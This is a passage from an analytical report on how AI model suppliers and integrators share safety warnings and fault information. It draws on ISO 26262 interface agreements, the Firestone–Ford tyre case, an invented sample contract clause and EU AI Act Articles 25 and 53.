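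Some interviewees developed new products from older ones, but the parent company kept the detailed design documents for the inherited functions. They needed those documents to work out how old and new parts would affect each other. Wang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why they lacked them, including a lack of trust between cultures, different national regulations, limited access rights and incomplete records. A parent company normally risks less by sharing design details with its subsidiary than with an outside customer. If even the subsidiary doesn't receive them, removing a confidentiality agreement between two independent companies may not be enough to get them shared.

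Confidentiality comes first in the study's list of ten challenges, but the concern is that safety information might leak. Employees were sometimes unsure of the rules. One said that he and his colleagues did not clearly know the regulations and avoided emailing safety requirements, "just following our experiences". Unclear rules may therefore keep people from sharing safety information that they are allowed to share.

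Some safety information also went unshared for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. Some safety engineers saw no need to share their knowledge with purchasing and sales staff, who they thought could contribute little to a safe product. But these staff are often the ones who deal with suppliers and customers, so they may be negotiating terms without knowing which hazards to ask about.

Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, interviewed twelve practitioners at six European companies in the automotive and medical industries. Security evidence, such as test results and risk analyses, supports a claim that a product can withstand attack, but it is awkward to share because it can also help attackers. Participants at one company expected people to stop leaving so much data open to everyone, and exchanges to become slower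 and more bureaucratic.

The study reports no supplier refusing outright to provide evidence. A truck maker in the sample audits its suppliers, asks for their certificates and analyses risks with their developers. This shows that outsiders can inspect sensitive material under agreed conditions, at least when the customer is large enough to insist. A small integrator renting a model from a large AI company may not be able to.

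The companies' bigger problems were finding skilled staff and deciding how much evidence was enough. They also often didn't realise that a document they already had was security evidence. B makes a similar mistake when it files the nurses' corrections as ordinary edits. Many of the companies that Mohamad and colleagues approached said that nobody there was working on the subject yet, so the six that took part were probably better organised than most.

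### Firestone's claims data and Ford

The failures of Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers show what happened when a supplier had data that its customer lacked. The tread on some of these tyres separated while the vehicle was moving, which could make the driver lose control. On August 9, 2000, Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres. FleetOwner's *Ford Answers Firestone’s Testimony* links the recalled tyres to at least 203 traffic deaths in the United States involving Explorers. The hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2000) includes September 2000 testimony from Ford, Firestone, the insurer State Farm and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

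Ford did not get Firestone's records of compensation claims for failed tyres until late July 2000, about two weeks before the recall. Carmakers provide the warranty for most parts of a new vehicle, so they receive reports of faults in those parts, but the tyre maker provides the warranty for the tyres. Ford's chief executive, Jac Nasser, told Congress that the company therefore had no comparable data of its own.

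Firestone had held the claims data for years. In testimony published by Just Auto, Nasser said that Firestone "failed to share critical claims data" that might have led to an earlier recall. He added that Firestone's executives had just acknowledged finding significant patterns of tread separation as early as 1998. An index of Firestone documents compiled by the consumer group Public Citizen lists graphs that sorted light-truck tyre claims from 1993 to 1995 by pattern of damage, and a claims analysis dated January 1997. Firestone said it had used claims to estimate its costs and had judged the tyres by other data, such as warranty returns. If so, the division of labour kept the claims data from some of Firestone's own engineers as well as from Ford.

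Nasser attributed the gap to Firestone's silence and the separate warranties, not to a contract. His account also served Ford's interests, and Ford had received warnings of its own. According to EBSCO's *Bridgestone/Firestone Announces Massive Recall*, the tyres had been implicated in numerous fatal accidents in Saudi Arabia, where a recall began in July 1999. A Ford memo from that year suggested that Firestone had tried to conceal information about defective tyres there. According to the memo, Firestone's lawyers worried that a campaign there would oblige the company to notify US regulators, because it sold the same tyre in the United States. Ford therefore had grounds for suspicion by 1999, but it did not have the American figures that would have confirmed it.

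Firestone in turn blamed Ford for telling Explorer owners to inflate the tyres to only 26 pounds per square inch, less than Firestone recommended. Ford knew more about the vehicle and Firestone knew more about the tyre, so neither company alone could easily rule out the other's explanation.

An outsider found the pattern with much less data than Firestone had. According to Auburn University, Sam Boyden, a researcher at State Farm, looked into Firestone tread failures in July 1998 after a call from a claims handler. He found 20 cases going back to 1992 and emailed NHTSA. No confidentiality agreement prevented him from warning the regulator, but it thanked him and did not act on the information until early 2000, well over a year later.

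Even after the recall, Ford did not have all the data it wanted. In the lawsuits that followed, it complained that Firestone was trying to keep Ford's statistical expert from seeing records of returned tyres. FleetOwner reports that Billy Tauzin, the chairman of the House committee, said he was giving Ford all the claims and tread-separation information the committee had gathered. By then the two companies had ended their relationship, which had lasted about a century.

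On the day of Nasser's first testimony, Ford promised better analysis of tyre safety data and consistent information for governments around the world, according to The Auto Channel's *Ford CEO Announces Safety Initiatives During Congressional Testimony* (2000). Congress made such reporting compulsory in the TREAD Act, which became law on November 1, 2000. Manufacturers of vehicles and of equipment such as tyres must now tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding on a safety campaign abroad for a product substantially similar to one they sell in the United States. The Act also required NHTSA to write early-warning rules, under which larger manufacturers regularly send it figures on deaths, injuries, property damage and warranty claims.

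The reports go to the regulator, NHTSA, which keeps some of the figures confidential, including those on warranty claims. The Act did not require Firestone to send its claims data to Ford. A carmaker that wants a supplier's full data still has to get it from the supplier.

### How much each cause explains

The division of labour is the cause with the broadest support. It appears in the accounts of AI engineers who expected the next company to deal with bias, safety engineers who saw no point in telling the sales department, and a tyre maker that treated accident claims as a cost. It can stop even the shortest warning, because nobody considers whether to disclose anything. In the triage case, neither company would send a warning if A's engineers didn't see B's input form as their concern and B's support staff didn't see the model as theirs.

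Competitive value is probably the next most important reason for withholding safety information, and it may be the most important for detailed data. Sandhaus and colleagues' interviewees wanted to protect the knowledge contained in whole datasets. A would have the same reason to withhold its test set and failed repairs, but much less reason to withhold a one-sentence instruction for B to write out the units.

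Some safety information stays inside a company because nobody there recognises it. B has the nurses' corrections but does not know that they are evidence of a fault, and some companies in Mohamad and colleagues' study had evidence that they had not recognised as evidence. Such companies could not pass the information on even if every contract allowed it. The division of labour is often the cause, but a company can also miss a pattern because each of its customers sees only a few cases.

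The role of liability is harder to judge. It is one of the four concerns about crash data, and it appears in the Ford memo. Participants in Mohamad and colleagues' study thought good evidence could help a company show what it had done to prevent a flaw, but could also be used by the opposing party in a lawsuit. Employees may be reluctant to tell a researcher that their company stays silent to avoid being sued, so interviews could easily understate this cause.

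The contract comes last as an independent cause, but that ranking is uncertain. Companies use confidentiality agreements to protect their advantage, so an interviewee may mention the advantage and not the agreement. These studies also mostly concern information that a company holds about its own products. The agreement between A and B matters more when B wants to repeat A's warning to C, and none of these studies looked closely at such warnings.

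The four interview studies include a total of 111 people. They can show that a cause exists and how it works, but not how often it determines what a company does. The ranking of the middle three causes is therefore especially uncertain. A more direct test would be to ask companies about the last safety warning they received from a partner, whom else they wanted to tell, and what stopped them.

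## Safety clauses in the contract between supplier and integrator

The confidentiality agreement between A and B allows A to warn B about "6u" but does not make anyone responsible for doing so. The supply contract, under which B rents the model, could assign that responsibility. Carmakers and their suppliers already assign such responsibilities in a development interface agreement, which sets out who does each safety task and what each company must show the other. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has required this agreement since 2011.

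### How carmakers and suppliers divide safety work

The customer and the supplier both sign the development interface agreement. Under part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), they share responsibility for complying with the standard, and the same rules apply to every subcontract. For example, a carmaker has an agreement with the company that makes its brake controller, and that company has another with its own software supplier. Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), an episode of a podcast for safety engineers, recommends starting the agreement while the supplier is preparing its offer and finishing it by the start of the project. At that stage, neither company has found a fault it might prefer to keep quiet about.

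The standard lists eleven things the agreement must contain, beginning with the names of both companies' safety managers. Each manager looks after a safety plan. The plan names the person who performs, reviews or approves each activity, as Frese, Hatebur and colleagues (2018) explain from work at Ford in *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*.

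For every safety activity, the agreement states which company is responsible, which one helps and which one is only told the result. The carmaker usually checks whether the finished vehicle is safe, but some tasks need several companies. ResilTech (2021), an Italian engineering consultancy, gives the example of calculating how well a control unit copes with random hardware faults. The unit's maker does the calculation, the carmaker sets the threshold, and the makers of chips and software supply details of their parts. ResilTech also asks whether a carmaker could hide its safety goals (its top-level safety requirements) from the supplier, and points out that the calculation measures faults against those goals. B would have the same difficulty if it wanted to keep its plans secret, because A cannot judge how serious a misread "u" is unless it knows that someone will act on the dose.

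The agreement also settles how much of each document the other company sees. According to Frese and colleagues, the supplier may hand a document over or let the customer read it only on site, and it may provide a full or a short version. They suggest that the agreement list the documents the companies will not exchange. VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), a template from the German car industry's association, marks most documents "short as deliverable and full at location", meaning that the supplier hands over a summary and shows the complete document on its own premises. In the summary of its security argument, for example, the supplier gives evidence that it has taken the measures the customer required and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

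A and B could sort A's knowledge of the dose fault in the same way.

| What A has | What B gets |
|---|---|
| The list of abbreviations that the model misreads, with workarounds | The file |
| The results of A's tests | A summary with error rates |
| The test items behind those rates | A reading of selected items at A's office, shuffled and without copies |
| The order of A's training stages and the details of its failed repairs | Nothing |

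The third row addresses B's complaint that it has only A's word for the remedy. B's engineers would see real cases, and A would reveal a few of its exercises without the order that makes them valuable. Carmakers go further and send a team to assess the supplier. According to Frese and colleagues, the team examines the supplier's documents and processes, then recommends accepting the component, accepting it on conditions or rejecting it. A certificate from a third party is a weaker substitute. Embedded Computing Design's *Managing functional safety in complex automotive supply chains* quotes Thomas Maier of the testing company TÜV SÜD, who warns that with a certificate for a given safety level "you cannot really be sure what is behind it".

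Reading on site may not satisfy every customer. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, held a focus group with three experts, two of them from carmakers. The experts said that a carmaker needed full transparency into suppliers' safety-critical components, including their design, before it could use them in its own safety argument. They would have preferred to treat them as black boxes with stated assumptions and guarantees, but no standard for this had emerged. Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, studied two Swedish vehicle makers and expected suppliers to want some evidence kept private. They recommended hiding it behind a label that still shows the customer whether the evidence is valid.

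### What happens when a supplier finds a new hazard

A carmaker usually keeps a hazard log, which records known hazards and their status. ResilTech notes that suppliers may find new hazards while developing hardware or software, and that the carmaker's hazard analysis should include these findings. A supplier may also discover that a planned safety mechanism works less well than expected, which can force the carmaker to change the safety concept for the whole vehicle.

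Under the standard, the companies should keep exchanging information while they work. Gerstmayr (2014), in *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant*, summarises one clause of the 2011 edition as rules for mutual reporting and handling changes. In an example from the standard's annex, the customer sends its technical safety concept and relevant parts of its design. The supplier replies with questions, conflicts it has noticed, technical limits and updated models of how its component can fail.

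VDA's template adds a useful row for A and B called "triggers", in which the companies agree in advance how much information is enough for one to inform the other. Without such an agreement, an engineer with a worrying but unexplained result may wait for certainty before reporting it.

Many real agreements cover less than this. According to Applied FuSa, they often consist of a table of documents and leave out the activities behind the documents, any other information to be shared, and the methods for exchanging protected information. A newly found fault is not yet recorded in a document, so A could supply every document in the table and never mention "6u".

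The standard also exempts some off-the-shelf components, such as operating systems and software libraries, if they meet other conditions. A general-purpose AI model that thousands of companies rent is more like an operating system than a brake controller built to order, so an AI supplier could reasonably object that the carmakers' agreement was never meant for it. One of the alternative conditions is that the supplier develops the component on stated assumptions, which the customer checks in its own product. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline* describes the safety manual for such a component, which lists constraints and required activities for using it. Because a manual written before the sale cannot list faults that the supplier finds afterwards, an AI supplier could do without most of the carmakers' paperwork and still need a duty to send warnings.

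### A sample clause

The following clause is an invented example, and lawyers would have to adapt it to the law that governs the contract. It belongs in the supply contract and takes priority over the earlier confidentiality agreement.

The contract lets each company use the other's confidential information to find, assess and reduce risks of harm from the model or any product built on it, including other customers' products. A company with reason to believe that a fault could seriously harm someone must notify the other within two working days, even if it does not know the cause, and a near miss is enough to require notice. The notice describes the fault, when it occurs, what users can do, and any obvious remedy known to make matters worse. Each company names a safety contact and a deputy, who may speak to their counterparts without prior approval. What they say is confidential, apart from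 the contents of a notice. The recipient may pass those contents to affected users and authorities without asking the sender, and they may repeat them. The recipient may not use a notice for marketing or to develop a competing model, but may use it to restrict, withdraw or replace its own product. A notice leaves out source code, training data and test sets unless the recipient's safety contact has agreed to receive them. Receiving a notice is not in itself evidence of using the sender's trade secrets, and between the companies, sending one does not admit fault or liability.

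Suppose A's engineer confirms the dose fault on a Monday and tells A's safety contact. By Wednesday, A's contact has phoned B's and sent a half-page note. In it, A's contact explains that the model can read "u" after a number as a zero, so B should have the units written out before the text reaches the model. The note also warns B against instructing the model to expand every abbreviation, because it then gets others wrong. This warning reveals one result of A's failed repairs, but it saves B from making the same mistake. A does not share the test set or anything else it learned from the repairs.

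B's contact can now show the notice to the support staff, because their work falls within the wider purpose in paragraph 1. They recognise the nurses' corrections and find, say, 14 of them from the past three months. B tells C the same day, and C may tell the hospital across town. B also sends A a count for each abbreviation, but not patients' letters or B's instructions to the model. Unlike the old agreement, the clause clearly lets A use those figures to retrain the model for everyone.

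The clause does not oblige A to give B an error rate, which B needs before it can decide whether to withdraw the product for a week. B still has to get that information through the schedule of documents, which provides for a summary of test results and a visit to A's office.

The clause might have failed if the warning had to start with B. B's staff took the near misses for ordinary edits, so B arguably had no reason to believe that anything was wrong. A numerical trigger would help, such as an agreement that three tenfold dose corrections in one month go to B's safety contact, whatever the staff think caused them.

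A will probably object to paragraphs 4 and 5. Once C is allowed to repeat the warning, D's sales staff will hear of it, and paragraph 5 does not bind them. B may also use the notice as a reason to move to D's model. A could ask for narrower wording, but that would protect only the fact of the misreading, which is doubtful as a trade secret anyway. Paragraph 6 matters more to A because it keeps the test set out of routine notices. It also helps B, whose engineers can read a warning without much fear that A will later accuse them of copying. However, paragraph 6 binds only A and B, and A could still sue if it had other evidence that B had used its secrets.

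### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, will require a written agreement for some products. Article 25 concerns high-risk AI systems, including those that triage emergency patients. The Act calls the company that puts such a system on the market its provider, so B would be the provider of the triage product even though A made the model.

The article's fourth paragraph requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, adds that suppliers should give this assistance without compromising their intellectual property or trade secrets. The Act does not settle in detail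 what happens if these aims conflict, for instance if B could prove its product accurate only with A's test set. Inspecting the test set at A's office would be one way to serve both aims.

A contract that met only the requirements of Article 25 would cover less than the sample clause. The article sets no deadline for warnings and does not require named contacts. Its fourth paragraph covers only assistance given to the provider, so it gives A no right to B's record of near misses. Article 53 separately requires makers of general-purpose models to give integrators technical documentation.

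No company has to sign an Article 25 agreement yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Article 25 is in section 3. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026). B's date would depend on whether its software counts as an emergency triage system or is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

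The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements, but the Act sets no deadline. B therefore cannot count on having official wording to show A.

Contracts have to fill gaps even where detailed rules exist. Several overlapping regulations and standards apply to software flaws in modern cars. *Cross-Boundary Vulnerability Management for SDVs* (2026) uses a 38-row matrix to match a carmaker's obligations to the evidence that would satisfy them, and 19 of the links exist only by contract.

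### Standard terms that nobody negotiates

A carmaker can refuse to buy from a supplier that will not sign, but B is more likely to have clicked "accept" on terms that A offers to everyone. In the versions published in 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's services agreement both made the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suited its purpose, and both disclaimed warranties about the service. Under these terms, B has to find the dose fault itself. Suppliers revise their terms frequently, so an integrator has to check the current version.

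Standard terms can nevertheless contain a duty to warn. Large AI suppliers promise to tell business customers about leaks of personal data, because EU data-protection law requires a company that processes such data for a customer to notify that customer of a breach without undue delay. They manage this for thousands of customers. The promise does not cover a wrong dose, which is not a data leak, but the example makes it harder to argue that notifying every integrator is impractical.

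B alone has little chance of getting A to agree to the sample clause. It might do better if many integrators asked for the same wording, as German car companies can with the template from VDA, which represents more than 675 companies. A might even prefer a single clause to negotiating separately with each hospital supplier. Article 25 should give integrators another argument once it applies, because the original provider of an AI system will normally have to cooperate with a customer that turns it into a high-risk one. That duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier could put that statement in its terms and owe less help to the customers whose products can do the most damage.

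The clause also has to be part of a contract. If B rents A's model through a cloud company, A and B may have no agreement with each other, and A may not know that B exists. The cloud company would have to accept the clause from A and offer it to B. If each step allows two working days, B might not hear about the fault until four working days after A finds it. ISO 26262 deals with such chains by applying its requirements at every level, but its enforcement depends on the carmakers at the top.

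### Lawyers and the fear of admitting fault

Paragraph 3 lets the safety contacts talk before a lawyer has approved the conversation. A contact who is unsure of the rules may still ask for approval, much as engineers in Wang and colleagues' study avoided email because they were unsure of the rules. A's lawyers could reduce the delay by approving a short form once, with fields for the fault, the conditions and the workaround, and receiving a copy of each notice as it goes out. Some lawyers would resist giving up the chance to rewrite individual warnings, because a warning may later be used as evidence in court.

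Paragraph 7 only partly reassures them. It stops B from treating the notice as an admission, but an injured patient has not signed the contract and could still use the notice against A. The senior lawyer whom Mohamad and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study faced a similar choice about security cases, which are structured arguments that a product is secure. If the company used one in court, its opponents could look for weaknesses in it. The lawyer still thought it much better for liability to write the security case during development, because a company that wrote one only after being sued would have to explain why it had waited. That is one lawyer's opinion about a different kind of document, but the reasoning partly applies to A. The engineer's test results already show that A knew about the dose fault on Monday, and a court could order A to produce them. A notice sent on Wednesday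 adds little to that evidence, and it shows that A acted.

The argument is weaker when nobody has written the suspicion down. A notice would then be the first record that A knew anything, so A's lawyers would have a real reason to advise waiting. Paragraph 2 still requires a notice, but B would find it hard to prove a breach.

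## Documents that state limits of use without revealing the design

An integrator needs to know how a component behaves, and under which conditions, while it is still designing its product, long before the supplier finds a fault and issues a warning notice. The supplier can often describe both without explaining how the component works. For example, the leaflet in a box of tablets tells patients the dose and the medicines to avoid, but not how the factory makes the tablets.

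### Safety manuals for components without a known customer

ISO 26262, the carmakers' safety standard, includes guidance for a "safety element out of context", which is a component that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind, such as a chip it hopes to sell to many carmakers.

The chip maker doesn't know what hazards the vehicle will have, so it has to make assumptions. It might assume that the chip will help control the brakes, that a failure could therefore kill someone, and that a separate circuit will restart the chip if it stops responding. It designs the chip to be safe under these assumptions and lists them in the safety manual, along with what the chip does when it detects a fault. A carmaker that buys the chip compares each assumption with its own design. If the vehicle has no circuit to restart the chip, the carmaker has to add one or ask the chip maker whether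 the chip would be safe without it.

The public manual leaves out the chip's circuit design. Chip makers commonly give their detailed failure analyses only to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

A's model is in a similar position to the chip, because A trained it without knowing what B would build.

### Assumptions and guarantees

The supplier promises that if condition P holds, the component guarantees Q. An integrator that wants to rely on Q must make sure that P holds in its product. If the part of the product that feeds the component guarantees R, the integrator must show that R implies P. The integrator does not need to know why P leads to Q, which would reveal the supplier's design. If P fails, the component may still work, but the supplier does not guarantee Q.

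By the same logic, a supplier can replace a component without warning anyone if the new version assumes no more than the old one and guarantees no less. Suppliers of rented AI models replace them often, so someone has to check this each time. Existing methods offer little help. Steghöfer and colleagues examined R-Scrum and SafeScrum, two methods for developing safety-critical software in short cycles, and found that both are designed for a single team and give little guidance on involving suppliers.

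For the dose fault, A could write a one-page entry in a safety manual. A would guarantee that the model reports a wrong dose at most once in 10,000 doses (an invented figure) if the letter is in typed English and every unit is written out. Even that error rate could harm someone, so A would also assume that a trained person checks each dose.

| A's assumption | What B does about it |
|---|---|
| The letter is typed in English | B's product rejects letters in other languages |
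| Every dose has its unit written out | A small program, the converter, changes "6u" to "6 units" before the text reaches the model |
| A trained person checks each dose before acting on it | B cannot ensure this, so it makes the check a condition in its own instructions to C |

A also reports that the model misreads 2% of doses written with "u". If C's letters contain 12,000 doses in three months, 720 of them written that way, B should expect the model without the converter to misread about 14 of the 720, plus about one of the other doses. B's logs for three months contained 14 corrections by nurses, which roughly agrees with A's figure unless the nurses missed some errors.

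In B's tests, the converter catches 98% of the abbreviations. About 14 doses would still reach the model with a "u", and at a 2% error rate the model would misread 0.3 of them. The remaining doses would add about 1.2 errors. The total would fall from about 15.5 wrong doses in three months to about 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the abbreviations the converter misses are no harder for the model than the rest. An unusual space or a stray full stop, for example, may well make them harder. If the model misread half of them, there would be about 8 wrong doses. B therefore needs to test the converter and the model together. B could also make the product hold back any dose whose unit it does not recognise and ask a nurse to type the dose in.

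A should say how many doses it tested, because the strength of its guarantee depends on that number. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when p exceeds about 3/n. To claim an error rate below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, A therefore needs about 30,000 tests without an error. The test material also has to resemble the letters that C's doctors write.

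B can check some of this without A's test set. Because B rents the model, it can send 1,000 made-up doses with "u" and count the mistakes. If A's figure is right, B should see about 20, and a count below 11 or above 29 would be a reason to question the figure. An outsider can check a claim about the model's behaviour more easily than a claim about how A trained it.

A's training data, the order of its training stages, its test set and the details of its failed repairs stay secret. D could learn from the manual how often A's model has trouble with "u", which might prompt D to check its own model. A could prevent this by giving the manual only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, but B would then need permission to pass the conditions on to C.

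### Model cards and system cards

The model card is the closest thing most AI companies have to a safety manual. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed it in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses, unsuitable uses, and test results for different groups of people and conditions. When AI companies release a major model, they also publish a system card, which is usually longer and describes how they tested the model and its safeguards for dangerous behaviour.

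Both kinds of card mostly report what the company measured. They seldom state what result an integrator can rely on if it meets certain conditions. B would not learn from a high score on medical exam questions that it should write out the units. A system card could run to hundreds of pages on cyberattacks and biological weapons without mentioning doses, because the company is looking for dangers that matter to everyone who uses the model.

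The cards are also public, so a company has to write them with its competitors in mind. In 2025 Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the AI industry had not yet settled on norms for transparency about its large general-purpose models and described "systemic opacity in key areas".

### What Article 53 of the AI Act gives integrators

In the EU, an integrator no longer depends entirely on what a supplier chooses to publish. *Article 53*, the European Commission's text of the law as amended in July 2026, requires makers of general-purpose AI models to prepare information, keep it up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The information must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the AI Act.

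This duty does not depend on a contract. If B rents A's model through a cloud company, A still has to make the information available to B. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt if their weights, architecture and instructions for use are public, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. An integrator that uses an exempt model has to rely on its own tests.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the formats and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The list also includes the model's architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), although B has little use for them. It omits test results, error rates and known failures.

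Suppliers can show that they comply by following *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks who should receive each item. Integrators should get their items without asking, but the AI Office and national authorities must request theirs and state the legal basis and purpose.

| Information about the model | What integrators get | What the AI Office can request |
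|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | A description | The same |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The number to two significant figures |
| Origin of the training data | Ticked boxes, such as "web crawling" or "user data" | Also how the supplier obtained and selected the data |
| Subjects, regions and languages the data covers | Nothing | A general description |
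| Steps taken to detect bias in the data | Nothing | A description |
| Results of the supplier's evaluation | Nothing specified | The results, under Article 53 itself |

The form sensibly protects the number of parameters by giving integrators a range and only the regulator the exact figure. It deals less well with ethical information. A trained its model on patient records, and it is uncertain whether the patients consented. B would see a tick beside a category such as "private non-publicly available datasets obtained from third parties", but only the authorities would see A's explanation of how it obtained the rights. A must also publish a summary of its training content, which might tell B more.

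B can reasonably argue that A must disclose the dose fault anyway, because Annex XII is only a minimum and B could hardly understand the model's limitations without knowing that it turns six units into 60. The argument is weaker for details such as A's test set and failed repairs. A could probably withhold those, since Article 53 applies "without prejudice to" the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. Withholding the misreading itself would be harder to defend, because it is doubtful that the misreading is a trade secret. Article 53 does not set out how to settle borderline cases, such as the error rate for each abbreviation.

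Under the code, B can ask for additional information that it needs to understand the model or comply with the Act, but it has to know what to ask for. A must provide the information within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances, again subject to trade secrets. The code also requires A to update its documentation when the recorded information changes, and to keep old versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. The form has no field for known failures, so A could find the dose fault without having to update it.

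### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a model's maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects makers to have their documentation ready.

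Integrators can also start a case themselves. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint channel for those who believe that a model's maker has failed in its duties on matters such as technical documentation. If A refused to give B any error rates, B could complain there, though it might hesitate while it depends on A's model. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that draft procedural rules from October would let companies see the case file only through outside advisers. Such a rule could keep A's engineers from seeing confidential material that B submitted.

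The Office would probably have higher priorities than a complaint about abbreviations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In September a Commission spokesman, asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, pointed out that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone under these rules.

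### What vendors wrote when US governments asked

It is too early to judge the documents that Article 53 requires, but a similar form in the United States has been studied. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, asks companies that sell AI to governments to complete a FactSheet with 23 open questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed FactSheets and reports interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies.

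Two of the researchers separately scored how much information each FactSheet gave, then resolved their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 received the top score for this. But 22 received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its dataset "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results, though 18 of them mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number but did not describe the test behind it, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported results on a public dataset, so agencies could not easily compare products.

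The interviews suggest several reasons. Some vendors treated the FactSheet as advertising, since the coalition publishes many of the completed ones in a searchable registry. When the form asked about performance, several reported business benefits, such as cutting the time it takes to write a report by 70 to 90%. Others feared that competitors would read their answers in the registry or obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge".

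Some vendors could not answer because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4, and the models' makers had not told them what data they had used or under what licences. Kuehnert and colleagues describe these vendors as unable, rather than unwilling, to disclose. B would be in the same position if C asked whether patients had consented to the use of their records in training. Several participants suggested adding standard answers for widely used models to the form. This would save each vendor from guessing, but someone would still have to get the answers from the model's maker.

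The scores measure how much vendors wrote, so a detailed but false answer could still score well. The vendors were also not a random sample, because companies usually had to complete a FactSheet to join the coalition or sell to its members. Most of the fears in the interviews are about publicity, so a private document under a confidentiality agreement might contain more. This is one reason to expect better answers from A to B than from a vendor to the public. But a vendor that had never measured its error rate could not report it, even in confidence.

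Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the FactSheet to start a conversation and add independent audits, trials or tests of their own. One agency employee described a vendor that answered imperfectly but openly because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha". Suppliers may therefore put more in a document if they expect the customer to ask about a weakness before considering cancelling the contract.

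### Asking for totals and assuming the worst

A customer can sometimes plan safely with incomplete information. *Incorporating Sustainability in Electronics Design* (Englhardt, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with seven specialists in measuring the environmental impact of products and ten electronics designers. The specialists need to know which materials and how much energy went into each part, but suppliers fear that these details would reveal their manufacturing methods. One interviewee called intellectual property the "number one concern" among suppliers.

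Another specialist, with 35 years' experience, told suppliers to combine whatever they considered confidential. They could report the total quantity of chemicals they bought and the price, without naming the chemicals. He then assumed the worst case. This is one person's account of one method, and the study concerns environmental impact, but the reasoning also applies to safety. The customer gets a figure it can plan with, and a supplier whose true figure is better than the worst case has a reason to reveal more.

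If A said only that the model misreads between 0.5 and 4% of doses with "u", B could plan for 4%, or about 29 wrong doses in three months. If A gave no figure, B could treat all 720 as wrong and have a pharmacist check about eight a day, which a hospital might accept for a while. But B can plan for the worst in these ways only because it already knows that "u" causes trouble. To guard against a fault that nobody has mentioned, it would have to treat every output as wrong.

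The electronics study also shows how quickly information becomes harder to get further up a supply chain. One cloud-industry specialist said customers had "zero leverage" over their suppliers' suppliers, and estimated that only 5 to 10% of suppliers had the data ready or were keen to provide it quickly. Another described suppliers repeatedly entering the same information in different customers' forms. An AI supplier with thousands of integrators would have reason to prefer one standard document to avoid the same repetition.

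### How these documents fail

Vague text is the most common failure in the FactSheets. A sentence such as "the model may make mistakes with medical text" is true of every model, so B cannot design anything around it. A useful entry states the input, the error, its frequency and the number of tests behind that figure. A precise guarantee can also be useless if it rests on too broad an assumption. If A assumes that nobody will use the model for medical purposes, its guarantee holds in theory but does not apply to B's product. A's lawyers may still prefer such an assumption to a list of abbreviations, because it may protect A in court.

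Sometimes a supplier leaves out an assumption because it no longer notices that it is making one. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its navigation unit reused software from Ariane 4, which could handle a certain value only up to a fixed limit. Ariane 4 never reached the limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster and exceeded it, so the unit shut down. The official inquiry found that the companies involved had agreed to leave the value unprotected and to omit Ariane 5's flight path from the unit's specification. The mass of documents had in effect, though unintentionally, hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. A longer system card could hide an assumption about doses in the same way.

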